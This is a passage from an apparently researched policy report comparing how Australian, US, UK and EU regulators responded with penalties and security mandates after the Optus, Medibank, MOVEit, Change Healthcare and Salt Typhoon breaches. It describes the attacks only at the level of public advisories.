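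Politics also helped the bill, since few legislators wanted to defend low fines for companies that lost passport numbers. The Greens called the bill a step forward and mainly complained that the regulator lacked the money to use its new powers. A Senate committee examined the bill in less than four weeks and recommended passing it. The committee had reservations about the law's reach over foreign companies and the meaning of "serious" and "repeated" breaches, which the Privacy Act did not define, but suggested that a separate review already under way should deal with them.

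### The slower instruments

The government took longer to create new obligations. In December 2022 it began work on a national cybersecurity strategy, which it published in November 2023. The Cyber Security Act followed a year later, on 29 November 2024, according to MinterEllison's *New ransomware payment reporting obligations in Australia*.

The Act requires a business to tell the government within 72 hours of paying a ransom or learning that someone has paid one on its behalf. The Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active* gives a start date of 30 May 2025 and an annual turnover threshold of A$3 million. The duty began six months after the Act became law, far sooner than the American equivalent, because the Act set out most of the duty and left details such as the threshold to short rules.

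Companies had seven months of leniency in practice, although MinterEllison had warned that there would be no grace period. HRD's *New reporting rules for ransomware payments* reported that the department would act only on "egregious non-compliance" until the end of 2025. The penalty is 60 penalty units, or about A$20,000. Courts can generally multiply such amounts by five for a company, but the result is still far below A$50 million.

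The duty would not have applied to either breach, because Medibank refused to pay and Optus is not known to have paid. The government should still learn more from it about attacks whose victims pay quietly.

The only security measures in the Cyber Security Act are standards that the government can set for smart devices. These do not protect a telephone company's customer database. The first standard resembles Britain's law on shared passwords and security updates. Mallesons' *The Cyber Security and Critical Infrastructure Rules have now been registered* notes that the government registered the rules on 4 March 2025 but delayed them for twelve months so that industry could prepare.

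A companion law of November 2024 came closer by extending the security duties of critical-infrastructure operators to some of the systems where they store important business data, which may include customer records. But most organisations that hold large collections of personal data do not run critical infrastructure.

No legal instrument since the breaches has specified which protections that wider class must adopt. A reform of the Privacy Act in December 2024 clarified that reasonable steps include "technical and organisational measures", without naming any. On the strict reading, this is a censored case because no qualifying rule has arrived after more than four years. A fair objection is that California's equally vague duty of reasonable security counted as a sector-wide mandate after Mirai. By that standard, Australia had its mandate before the breaches, and the problem was that companies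 had little reason to fear breaking it.

### The cases against the two companies

Optus and Medibank cannot face the higher penalties that their breaches prompted. The new amounts in the 2022 Act do not apply to anything done before it took effect, and the alleged failures ended in September and October 2022. Both companies therefore face the old maximum of A$2.22 million for each contravention.

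That limit may be less generous than it sounds. The OAIC alleges that Optus committed one contravention for each of 9.5 million people, which puts the maximum penalty at about A$21 trillion, several times the size of Australia's economy. No court would order anything close to that. But if judges count contraventions this way, the old ceiling was already too high to limit the penalty for any company that lost millions of records. The increase would then matter mainly because judges use the maximum as a measure of how seriously Parliament regards a contravention.

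In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered the first penalties under the Privacy Act, requiring Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach (Dieckmann, Weiss and colleagues, 2025, *Landmark privacy penalty*). The breach affected about 223,000 people, so the penalty came to about A$26 per person. It took place in February 2022, which meant the old maximum applied to this case too.

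The cases against Optus and Medibank have moved slowly. The OAIC sued Medibank on 5 June 2024, more than twenty months after the start date. Medibank said it would defend the case. It had already asked a court to pause the OAIC's investigation until a customers' class action was over, but the court dismissed the request, according to Wotton Kearney's *Data Breach Class Actions*.

The telecoms regulator sued Optus first, in 2024, under a 1979 law on the confidentiality of communications. The OAIC did not sue until August 2025, almost three years after the breach. Optus apologized and said it would consider the claims and respond in court (The New Daily, 2025). A week later the judge, Jonathan Beach, objected to the OAIC's "leisurely" timetable for filing its documents (Sinha, 2025, *Optus class action criticizes Australian watchdog's 'leisurely' privacy lawsuit*).

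Neither case has ended in a penalty. The judge has scheduled an eight-week hearing on the Optus breach from 7 June 2027 (Sinha, 2025, *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*). Medibank's trial will follow in October 2027 and should last at least four weeks, and the judge expects to issue judgments later (Maguire, 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*). The first ruling on whether either company's security was reasonable will therefore probably come about five years after the breaches, or later.

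The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, acted much sooner. From July 2023, about nine months after the breach, it required Medibank to hold an extra A$250 million in capital until the company finished an agreed programme of security improvements. This gave Medibank a direct financial reason to complete the programme. The regulator could move quickly because it already supervised Medibank closely and could change the company's capital requirement without going to court. However, the order applied only to Medibank.

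### Whether security practice changed

Dreyfus argued that companies should not be able to treat fines as "simply the cost of doing business". A penalty of 30% of turnover would get a board's attention and let each company choose the defences that suit its systems, but it deters only if boards think the regulator will use it. When Parliament debated the bill, the OAIC had brought one penalty case in more than eight years, against Facebook. Lai doubted that larger penalties would deter anyone unless the government also funded the regulator, which had just received A$5.5 million over two years for its response to the Optus breach.

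Lai also called the higher penalties a "band-aid solution" because they don't address how much data companies keep. Australian law requires telephone companies to retain identifying information about customers, even after they leave, so Optus had a legal reason to hold some of the records the thief took. Raising the fine for losing those records doesn't allow a company to delete them.

Parliament addressed the gap in enforcement two years later. Clyde & Co's *Cyber and privacy law update* (2025) describes three tiers of penalty introduced by the December 2024 reform. The OAIC can issue notices of up to A$330,000 to companies for specified administrative failures without going to court. Courts can impose up to A$3.3 million for non-serious breaches, and the 2022 amounts still apply to serious ones. OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that it had issued its first infringement and compliance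 notices under the new powers, more than four years after the Optus breach.

Sanjose (2026), in *Mega breaches nearly triple as health sector tops Australia's data breach count*, reported OAIC figures showing that breaches affecting more than a million people rose from 4 to 11. This is weak evidence that the penalties failed, because the number also depends on how many attackers there are and how skilled they have become, and it might have been higher without the new law. Data on companies' defences would be more useful, such as how many companies have deleted old records or stopped accepting a password alone for remote access since 2022, but no Australian agency appears to publish it.

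## MOVEit, 2023, and the absence of a new mandate

Australia raised its privacy penalties 81 days after Optus announced the theft of about 9.5 million people's records. In May 2023 a criminal group used MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data on perhaps ten times as many people. No government appears to have written a new security requirement in response.

### The campaign

Organisations use MOVEit Transfer, a product of the American company Progress Software, to exchange large or sensitive files such as pension and medical records. Users reach it through a website connected to a database. The site had a flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker hides a database command in text sent to a website and the database runs it. Programmers had known for many years how to prevent such flaws, but nobody at Progress knew that MOVEit had this one.

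The Cl0p group began using the flaw on 27 May, the Saturday of an American holiday weekend. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory written with the FBI, describes how the attackers installed a small program on each server, disguised by a name one character different from a genuine MOVEit file's. The program let them download data and create administrator accounts called "Health Check Service". These accounts were stored in the database, so the attackers could still get back in if a victim rebuilt only its web server.

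Progress learned of the attack on the evening of 28 May, warned customers on 30 May and published an advisory and a patch on 31 May, which this report uses as the start date. Cl0p copied its victims' files and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid, but it did not lock their computers. *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, a running tally by the security company Emsisoft, suggests that the group chose theft alone so that it could reach as many organisations as possible before a patch appeared. Cl0p had attacked three other file-transfer products since 2020. In the latest of those campaigns, months earlier, it claimed about 130 victims in ten days.

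Emsisoft's last count of victims, from June 2024, is 2,773 organisations and 95,788,491 people. This is the best figure available, but it is inexact. Someone whose bank and university both lost data may be counted twice. Some entries come from the website of Cl0p, which was not a reliable source. It said it had deleted the data it took from governments, then listed Ofcom, the British communications regulator, as a victim. Other organisations may never have disclosed a theft. An investigator who had worked on dozens of the cases told Insurance Journal (2023) that the exact number may never be known.

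The public also learned the size of the theft gradually. Emsisoft had counted 597 victims by early August 2023 and more than 2,700 by the following January.

### What became binding

CISA added the flaw to its federal patch list on 2 June, day 2. Security Affairs' *CISA adds Progress MOVEit Transfer zero-day to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* gives 23 June as the deadline for civilian agencies to fix it. As with Log4j, the entry counts as the first binding order.

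The entry probably prevented few thefts, because Cl0p had started its attacks six days before CISA listed the flaw, and the deadline fell almost four weeks after the first attacks. A CISA official said that many organisations installed the patch before the attackers reached them, but the private ones did so voluntarily. A patch order works best when defenders learn of a flaw before most attackers do, which did not happen with MOVEit.

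Everything else CISA issued was advice. In March 2024, CISA and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate SQL injection flaws, citing the MOVEit campaign as their reason. The alert is the clearest official response to the cause of the incident, but companies did not have to follow it.

No sector-wide mandate followed MOVEit in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Nine days after the start date, the White House budget office postponed the software attestations it had planned after SolarWinds.

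The EU had already adopted NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive for essential services, and a separate law for the financial sector in December 2022. It had also proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products like MOVEit. The British government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. Ministers justified it mainly with other incidents, such as a 2024 ransomware attack on a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The bill's new duties fall on service providers rather than on companies that sell software for customers to run themselves.

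MOVEit had produced no new mandate by December 2026, so it is a censored case with a delay of at least three and a half years. CISA's reporting rule is on its way, but no mandate is coming in response to MOVEit, and one may never arrive. Calling the governments concerned merely slow would understate their inaction.

### Two rules that were already in progress

Two American rules came out within months of the thefts, and people sometimes credit MOVEit with them.

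| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Delay from 31 May 2023 | First duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC disclosure rule | 9 March 2022 | 26 July 2023 | 56 days | 18 December 2023 |
| New York's amended cybersecurity rules for financial companies | 9 November 2022 | 1 November 2023 | 154 days | 1 December 2023 |

The SEC proposed its rule almost fifteen months before the MOVEit attack, and 448 of the 504 days between proposal and adoption had passed when MOVEit became public. In explaining the rule, the SEC (2023) cited attacks on prominent companies during 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. People understandably connect the rule with MOVEit, since Associated Press (2023) reported its adoption alongside the "slow-moving, often cryptic disclosures" that victims were then making.

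The SEC's changes to its proposal also suggest that MOVEit did not drive the rule. After more than 150 comment letters, the SEC narrowed what companies must disclose about an incident, allowed delays when the Attorney General finds a serious risk to national security or public safety, and dropped a requirement to describe directors' cybersecurity expertise. A commission reacting to a huge theft would more likely have made the rule stricter. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023) reports a narrow vote of three to two. MOVEit may have made the rule easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that it changed the outcome.

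The rule would not be a sector-wide mandate even if MOVEit had caused it. It requires listed companies to report serious incidents and to describe in their annual reports how their boards oversee cyber risk and what processes, "if any", they have for managing it. A company with no such processes can comply by saying so. Many MOVEit victims, including universities and state agencies, are not listed companies, so the rule does not cover them.

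DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) reports that five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind its incident-reporting requirement. A separate SEC proposal would have come closer to a security mandate by requiring investment companies and advisers to write policies for dealing with cyber risks. The SEC withdrew it in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *SEC withdrawals cyber rules for investment companies, advisers*.

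New York's rules do require security measures. The state's financial regulator first issued them in 2017 for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. The 2023 amendments required firms to use multifactor authentication more widely, keep an inventory of their computer systems and report ransom payments within 24 hours. The last deadlines fell in November 2025. The regulator had circulated a draft in July 2022, ten months before the attack, and formally proposed the amendments that November. The inventory requirement might have limited the damage at some firms by helping them find the vulnerable program quickly. Multifactor authentication would not have helped, because the attackers didn't need to log in as a legitimate user.

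### Notices, lawsuits and closed inquiries

Other channels handled the consequences of the theft under existing laws. Every American state requires organisations to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, and these notices supplied much of Emsisoft's count. They often came late because the organisation that lost the data might be several contracts away from the one that had collected it. In some cases, a company had hired a vendor whose contractor had a subcontractor that used MOVEit. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 84% of known victims were affected through an outside vendor. A notice lets people watch their accounts, but sending one doesn't require anyone to fix anything.

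Victims also sued. Federal courts gathered the cases before one judge in Massachusetts, Allison Burroughs, through multidistrict litigation, which lets similar lawsuits share their preliminary stages. The defendants include Progress and more than 100 organisations that used MOVEit or hired someone who did. Several of these organisations have settled.

| Defendant | Amount | Latest reported step |
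|---|---|---|
| Arietis Health, a medical billing company | $2.8 million | Agreed, August 2024 |
| National Student Clearinghouse, which holds student records | $9.95 million | Final approval, May 2025 |
| Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary | $8.5 million | Preliminary approval, August 2025 |
| Cadence Bank | $5.25 million | Approval sought, December 2025 |
| Union Bank & Trust, Nebraska | $2.4 million | Approval sought, March 2026 |
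| Bank of America and the accounting firm EY | $2.5 million | Approval sought, April 2026 |

The *IN RE* case page on Law360, a legal news service, lists these deals, which total about $31 million. The amounts per person are small. Emsisoft attributes 1.9 million affected people to Arietis, or about $1.50 each. The Bank of America and EY deal covers about 198,000 people, or nearly $13 each. Law360's *BofA, EY Strike $2.5M Deal To Settle MOVEit Breach Claims* (2026) reports that each person could claim for losses or take $100 in cash. The fund would run out after 25,000 cash payments, so the parties presumably expect most people not to claim.

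The two sides describe the remaining case differently. The plaintiffs' lawyers, in Cohen Milstein's *Federal Court Says MOVEit Data Security Breach MDL Can Move Forward* (2025), announced that the judge had "largely denied" the defendants' requests to dismiss two test cases. Progress Software's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, lists 23 of 33 claims as dismissed "in whole or in part". The company's figure includes partial dismissals and a further ruling in January 2026, so both accounts can be accurate. The negligence claim against Progress survived the first ruling, and it matters most here because a judgment on it could establish how carefully a software maker must check its code. Progress does not expect the litigation to end before mid-2027, four years after the theft.

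The attack has cost Progress little so far. In the six months to May 2026, the company spent $2.6 million on it after insurance and had revenue of $501 million. About $1.1 million of its $15 million in cyber insurance is left, so Progress will bear more of any later costs itself. A large judgment could still make the attack expensive, but until then other software makers have only a weak financial reason to learn from the case.

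Government inquiries into Progress, the maker of MOVEit, have so far produced no penalty. The Record's *SEC decides against penalizing MOVEit software maker* reported that the company had faced inquiries from dozens of privacy regulators, at least two state attorneys general, a federal law enforcement agency and the SEC. The SEC demanded documents in October 2023 and closed its inquiry in August 2024 without recommending action. By mid-2026 other authorities had also closed their inquiries, and none had brought a case against the company.

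The SEC gave no reasons. A security adviser told SC Media that Progress had not known of the flaw and that lawsuits already offered a remedy. The SEC had alleged that SolarWinds misled investors, which is different from having an undiscovered flaw. The timing may also have mattered, since a judge had dismissed most of the SolarWinds case the month before.

### Why so little followed

MOVEit caused no visible disruption. Banks stayed open and there were no petrol queues like those after Colonial Pipeline, so officials faced little pressure to act that week. That helps to explain why Colonial Pipeline led to a new mandate and MOVEit did not. However, Australia changed its law within three months of the Optus and Medibank breaches, even though both companies kept operating.

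The harm from stolen records is also hard to picture. A stolen birth date may lead to fraud years later or never, and the victim can rarely tell which breach was responsible. Emsisoft multiplied its count by an average cost of $165 per record to reach $15.8 billion, but called this an illustration. The Australian breaches caused the same kind of harm, so this cannot be the whole explanation either.

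The better explanation is that the victims had so little in common. Optus was one well-known company that lost the data of more than a third of Australia's population, and its customers knew whom to blame. Most people whose data was stolen through MOVEit had probably never heard of the program and learned of the theft from a pension fund or a university. By Emsisoft's count, education made up 39% of the affected organisations, health 20%, and finance and professional services 13%. Each American regulator or congressional committee saw part of the problem, and none was responsible for all of it.

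A new mandate was also harder to impose because no agency supervises the makers of file-transfer software, whereas TSA could give orders to pipeline companies. It would have required a new law, and legislators in Washington and Brussels could point to measures already under way. Progress, MOVEit's maker, was also a poor target for public anger because it issued a patch three days after learning of the attack.

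Legislators could have required makers of internet-facing products to test for SQL injection before release, and Cl0p's three earlier campaigns had shown that file-transfer software needed attention. Log4j also had victims in every sector and no supervisor for the software's makers, and Congress passed no law after it either. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that governments are least likely to act when an unsupervised product causes widely scattered harm.

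## Change Healthcare, 2024, and the proposed US health security rule

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company that passed claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. The attack delayed payments across the country for weeks. It hit a single company that already had a federal regulator and a security rule to follow, whereas MOVEit's victims had little in common and no agency supervised the software's maker. By December 2026, the attack had not led to a new binding security requirement.

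### The attack

Change handled about 15 billion transactions a year and, by its own account, touched one in three American patient records. On 12 February criminals used stolen credentials to log in to one of its remote-access portals. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told senators that the portal lacked multifactor authentication. The intruders moved through the network and copied data, then released ransomware on 21 February.

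UnitedHealth's own policy required multifactor authentication on every such system. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) noted that Change's experts had published articles in 2022 urging health companies to adopt similar measures.

The ransomware locked Change's systems on 21 February, and UnitedHealth disconnected them to contain the attack, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. TechTarget reports that Change disclosed the disruption the same day, so the delays below are measured from that date.

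Disconnecting the systems also cut off Change's customers. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance coverage, and hospitals and doctors could not collect payment for care they had already given. Many small practices keep little cash in reserve, and the Association of American Medical Colleges lists providers' cash-flow problems among the main points of the two congressional hearings on 1 May. UnitedHealth advanced $6.5 billion to providers and paid a ransom of $22 million in Bitcoin, according to HEAL Security's *UHG says it's rebuilding Change Healthcare with cloud-based security*. The hacking group's leaders reportedly kept the money and vanished, and a second group then demanded payment for the same files.

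Counting the victims took eighteen months. Change was still counting when it first reported to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in July 2024, so it gave a figure of 500 people, the minimum for a public listing. The final figure was 192.7 million (Becker's Hospital Review, *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*), which is more than half the US population and about twice Emsisoft's count for MOVEit. AHA (2024), the American Hospital Association's news service, called the attack the "most significant and consequential" in the history of US health care.

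### What the existing rule left open

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 required HHS to write security standards for electronic patient records. HHS issued the HIPAA Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. The rule covers insurers, most healthcare providers, and clearinghouses such as Change, along with contractors that handle patient data for them.

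The rule divides its detailed measures into "required" and "addressable". An organisation must adopt every required measure. For an addressable one, it must judge whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it decides against the measure, it must document why and use an equivalent safeguard, where one is reasonable. Encryption is addressable, so a clinic may lawfully leave its records unencrypted if it meets these conditions.

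HHS chose this design because commenters in 1998 had told it that a rural doctor and a hospital chain could not use the same technology. Encryption was also expensive and awkward at the time. In its 2025 proposal to revise the rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, HHS says it believes that many organisations treat "addressable" as "optional".

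Multifactor authentication is in a weaker position than encryption because the existing rule never mentions it. Organisations must have procedures to verify the identity of people seeking access, but can choose the method. In the proposal, HHS argued that a large company's failure to use multifactor authentication, as its chief executive had described it, would run counter to the existing rule. Elsewhere in the proposal, it conceded that an organisation without it "may argue that it is in compliance". To punish Change for the unprotected portal, HHS might therefore have to persuade a court that a password alone was unreasonable in 2024. It could probably do so, but would not have needed to if the rule had explicitly required multifactor authentication.

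HHS had already lost a similar argument. It fined M.D. Anderson, a Texas cancer hospital, about $4.3 million after the hospital lost patient data on unencrypted devices. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the fine, holding that the rule required "a mechanism" to encrypt data but did not specify how well the mechanism had to work.

Organisations also neglected duties that the rule stated clearly. In 2016 and 2017, HHS audited insurers, providers and clearinghouses and found that only 14% were substantially meeting their duty to analyse security risks, and 94% had not done enough to reduce those risks. The audits are old and covered only 207 organisations, but they suggest that poor enforcement was as much a problem as vague wording.

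### The proposed revision

HHS issued its proposal on 27 December 2024, day 310. It would abolish the "addressable" category and make nearly every measure compulsory. The main new controls, listed in HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, are:

- multifactor authentication and encryption, with limited exceptions;
- written procedures for restoring certain critical systems within 72 hours;
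- a network divided into segments;
- an inventory of equipment and software, and a map of where patient data travels;
- scans for vulnerabilities every six months, and a simulated attack and a compliance audit every year.

The proposed rule would require contractors to prove to their clients each year, through an expert's written analysis, that they had the technical safeguards in place. HHS expected organisations to include any AI software that handles patient data in their inventory and risk analysis.

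The proposed rule allows exceptions to multifactor authentication for emergencies, some medical devices, and older systems that can't support it, if the organisation has a plan to move its data off those systems. Change's portal would probably not have qualified for long, if at all. The proposed audit and inventory requirements might have mattered more than the authentication requirement, since UnitedHealth's own policy already required multifactor authentication and the company had failed to notice or fix a portal that lacked it.

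Much of this was under discussion before the attack. In 2022 an advisory committee had recommended ending the optional treatment of addressable measures, and in December 2023 HHS published a plan that included updating the rule. HHS had not proposed any text, so the revision does not count as a rule already in progress, but the 310 days measure how long HHS took to finish a draft it already intended to write. The attack probably made the draft more urgent and gave HHS an obvious example.

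### The cost and the objections

HHS estimated that the revision would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. By comparison, TSA estimated that its permanent pipeline and rail rule would cost $2.2 billion over ten years. HHS calculated that its rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%, but it did not predict a reduction of that size.

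The estimate is in tension with HHS's claim that most existing obligations "would not be substantially changed", which HHS used to justify giving organisations only the standard 180 days to comply after the rule took effect. A hospital that had treated encryption and network segmentation as optional would face a large project in those 180 days, even if HHS was right that it should have done the work years earlier.

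The proposal drew nearly 5,000 public comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Industry groups warned of the financial and regulatory burden on hospitals (Digital Health Insights, *HHS pushes sweeping HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027*, 2026). Hospitals could fairly add that they were victims of a supplier's mistake in the Change Healthcare attack, although the proposal would have bound the supplier too. In December 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations, led by CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, asked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it contradicted the administration's policy of deregulation, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

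The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, objected more narrowly in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would make passwords follow the advice of "authoritative sources" without naming any. It suggested a set of federal health-security guidelines, but noted that the programme behind them had published nothing new since 2024.

### The postponement

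President Trump took office 24 days after HHS issued the proposal, and his administration initially kept it. Its first regulatory agenda, in August 2025, set a target of May 2026 for the final rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Health Data Rule Update Targeted for Finish in 2026* (2025). HHS missed that date, and by mid-July 2026 it had moved the target to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long-term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes that agencies use the "long-term actions" label when they expect to take no action within twelve months.

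The revision had still not been finalised in early November 2026, when the EHR Association was urging HHS to start over with a new proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine took the new date as a sign that HHS still meant to finalise at least part of the rule.

| Step | Date | Delay from 21 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HHS opens its investigation of Change | March 2024 | About 3 weeks |
| New York adopts hospital security rules (already in progress) | 2 October 2024 | 224 days |
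| HHS proposes the revised Security Rule | 27 December 2024 | 310 days |
| First target for the final rule, missed | May 2026 | 2 years 3 months |
| Current target for the final rule | July 2027 | 3 years 5 months |
| Compliance date, if HHS meets that target | About March 2028 | About 4 years |

A shortage of staff or time cannot fully explain the delay, because HHS finished another HIPAA rule in November 2026. That rule changes the Privacy Rule, partly to reduce regulatory burdens, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2020. The Trump administration seems to have put its own proposal to loosen requirements ahead of its predecessor's proposal to tighten them.

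### New York, Congress and the investigation

New York State's hospital rules are the only new security requirements for healthcare that arrived soon after the attack, and the attack did not prompt them. The state's health department proposed them in December 2023, eleven weeks before Change shut down, and adopted them on 2 October 2024. From that day, hospitals had to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. They had until October 2025 to meet the other requirements, including a security programme, a chief information security officer and multifactor authentication for people connecting from outside the hospital's network. The attack may have discouraged hospitals from opposing the rules, but most of the text was written before it.

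The rules apply to the state's general hospitals, so they would not have covered Change. They do show that a health regulator supervising at most a few hundred hospitals can get from proposal to final rule in ten months. HHS's proposal had been pending for more than 23 months by December 2026. In it, HHS warned that differing state laws could create difficulties for organisations that operate in several states, and its delay makes those difficulties more likely.

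At the time of the May 2024 hearings, Ron Wyden, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, said his committee was drafting a bill. "The bigger the company the more significant your responsibilities," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. He and Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill that September. It would have required minimum security standards and yearly independent audits, removed the limits on HIPAA fines and given hospitals $1.3 billion towards the cost. A bipartisan bill led by Senator Bill Cassidy followed in November. It made fewer demands and offered grants to providers. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

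HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, opened investigations of Change and UnitedHealth within weeks. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the investigations concern whether a breach of patient data occurred and whether the companies complied with the HIPAA rules. No fine or settlement appears to have become public. Even a successful case might not cost UnitedHealth much, because the law caps fines at roughly $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision, and the company's annual revenue is around $400 billion. By contrast, Australia's 2022 penalties can reach 30% of a company's turnover.

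State law may cost the company more. Nebraska's attorney general sued over the breach, which he said exposed the sensitive information of nearly half the state's residents, and a court has allowed the case to proceed, according to The HIPAA Journal.

### A regulator without an emergency power

Change Healthcare is the first of these cases that has not yet led to any binding order. It is a censored case, with a delay of at least two years and nine months. HHS concluded that the Security Rule had to name the controls, and it has not yet made that change. The case therefore remains open, although one could argue that the rule was already a sector-wide mandate, as Australia's duty of reasonable steps arguably was, and that HHS needed only to enforce it.

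The case also counts against part of the explanation for MOVEit, where nobody supervised the product and the harm was scattered. The public could see the disruption at Change Healthcare and knew which company to blame, and Congress had long ago given HHS the authority to write security standards. But HHS lacked emergency powers like the TSA's and could act only through rulemaking. HIPAA requires at least 180 days between a change taking effect and the date organisations must comply, and HHS planned a further 60 days before the rule took effect. Even a final rule published on the day of the attack would not have bound anyone for eight months. US agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause, but courts read that exception narrowly, and a rule costing $9 billion in its first year would have drawn lawsuits immediately.

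HHS has usually been slow to issue HIPAA rules. Congress gave it 18 months to write the original security standards, and it took six and a half years. The 2013 revision took about two and a half years from proposal to final rule, and the July 2027 target implies roughly the same for the current security revision. Alder (2026) calculated in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* that the new Privacy Rule took five years and eleven months. At that pace, the security revision would appear in December 2030, almost seven years after the attack.

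## Salt Typhoon, 2024, and the telecom ruling that was withdrawn

HHS could respond to the Change Healthcare attack only by rewriting its security rule, which it has not finished. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, acted faster after Chinese spies broke into American phone networks in 2024. It declared that a 1994 wiretap law already required carriers to secure their networks. The requirement took effect 112 days after the intrusions became public, and a new FCC majority cancelled it ten months later.

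### What the hackers reached

On 26 September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a hacking group called Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into American internet providers. The delays below are counted from that date.

Counts of the victims differ. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) gives at least nine large American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The FCC's November 2025 order, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats*, gives at least eight and adds that the campaign affected dozens of countries. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) mentions hundreds of companies, a figure that presumably includes smaller firms and victims abroad.

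The hackers collected phone records and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. They also appear to have reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires carriers to build their networks so that they can pick out one customer's calls and copy them for investigators with a court order. A spy who could see the wiretap requests might learn which Chinese agents the United States was watching.

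The full extent of the hackers' access to these systems is not public. The FCC's January 2025 ruling, which has the same title as the November order, cites press reports that the hackers may have spent months or longer inside the infrastructure that handles wiretap requests. The privacy group EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) states without qualification that the hackers gained access to the requests.

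### Why removal took so long

The hackers mostly used publicly known flaws, so carriers could have closed many of the entry points earlier. But patching a router does not remove an intruder who is already inside. At Verizon, the hackers reportedly changed the settings of Cisco routers to copy data out. Such a change can look like routine administration, and a national carrier has many routers to check, some of them old. This probably explains much of the delay.

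T-Mobile caught its intruders early and largely avoided a wide breach, but it still searched for them for months before its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre in Washington state. A carrier can't disconnect equipment that millions of calls depend on.

In November 2025 the FCC said that attackers were still exploiting some of the same flaws. In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier federal crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

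A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA had warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, but CISA withheld it from the public for four years. The Senate passed a bill in July 2025 to force its release. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. This seems optimistic, because Congress has imposed none in the two years since the hacks became public. The hackers also did not get in through SS7, an old signalling protocol that the report identified as a weakness, although a former official told Gallagher that they used it for early reconnaissance.

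### A new reading of a 1994 law

The FCC already supervised the carriers, so it did not need a new statute to regulate them, but its usual procedure was slow. In 2022 it proposed requiring companies that transmit emergency alerts to have cybersecurity plans, and it was still considering the proposal in January 2025.

Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel instead proposed a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what existing law means. She had sent a draft to the other commissioners by 6 December 2024, day 71, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Chair Addresses Cybersecurity, Says CALEA Requires Network Vigilance* (2024). The commission adopted it on 15 January and published it the next day, with immediate effect.

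The ruling depends on section 105 of CALEA, which requires a carrier to ensure that anyone who intercepts calls within its "switching premises" has lawful authority and that one of its own employees has activated the interception. The FCC reasoned that a carrier can guarantee this only by keeping out everyone else, including foreign spies. It noted that Congress had dropped wording from earlier drafts that would have limited the duty to lawful wiretaps. In 2019 the FCC had cited section 105 as a reason for carriers to avoid equipment from untrusted suppliers, and the new ruling extended the duty to how carriers run their networks.

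The ruling did not list every requirement, but the FCC said that a carrier would be unlikely to comply without certain basic practices, such as changing default passwords, using multifactor authentication, and limiting each employee's access to what the job requires. A carrier that left known flaws unpatched would also appear to fall short. The FCC expected these measures across the whole company, because an intruder can break into an office computer and move from there towards the wiretap equipment.

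An agency can reinterpret an old law quickly because it claims to be describing a duty that already exists, so it generally doesn't have to publish a proposal, take comments or give companies time to prepare. The FCC needed only a majority of its own commissioners, while the SEC had to persuade a judge of its similar argument against SolarWinds, and lost.

### The proposed annual certification

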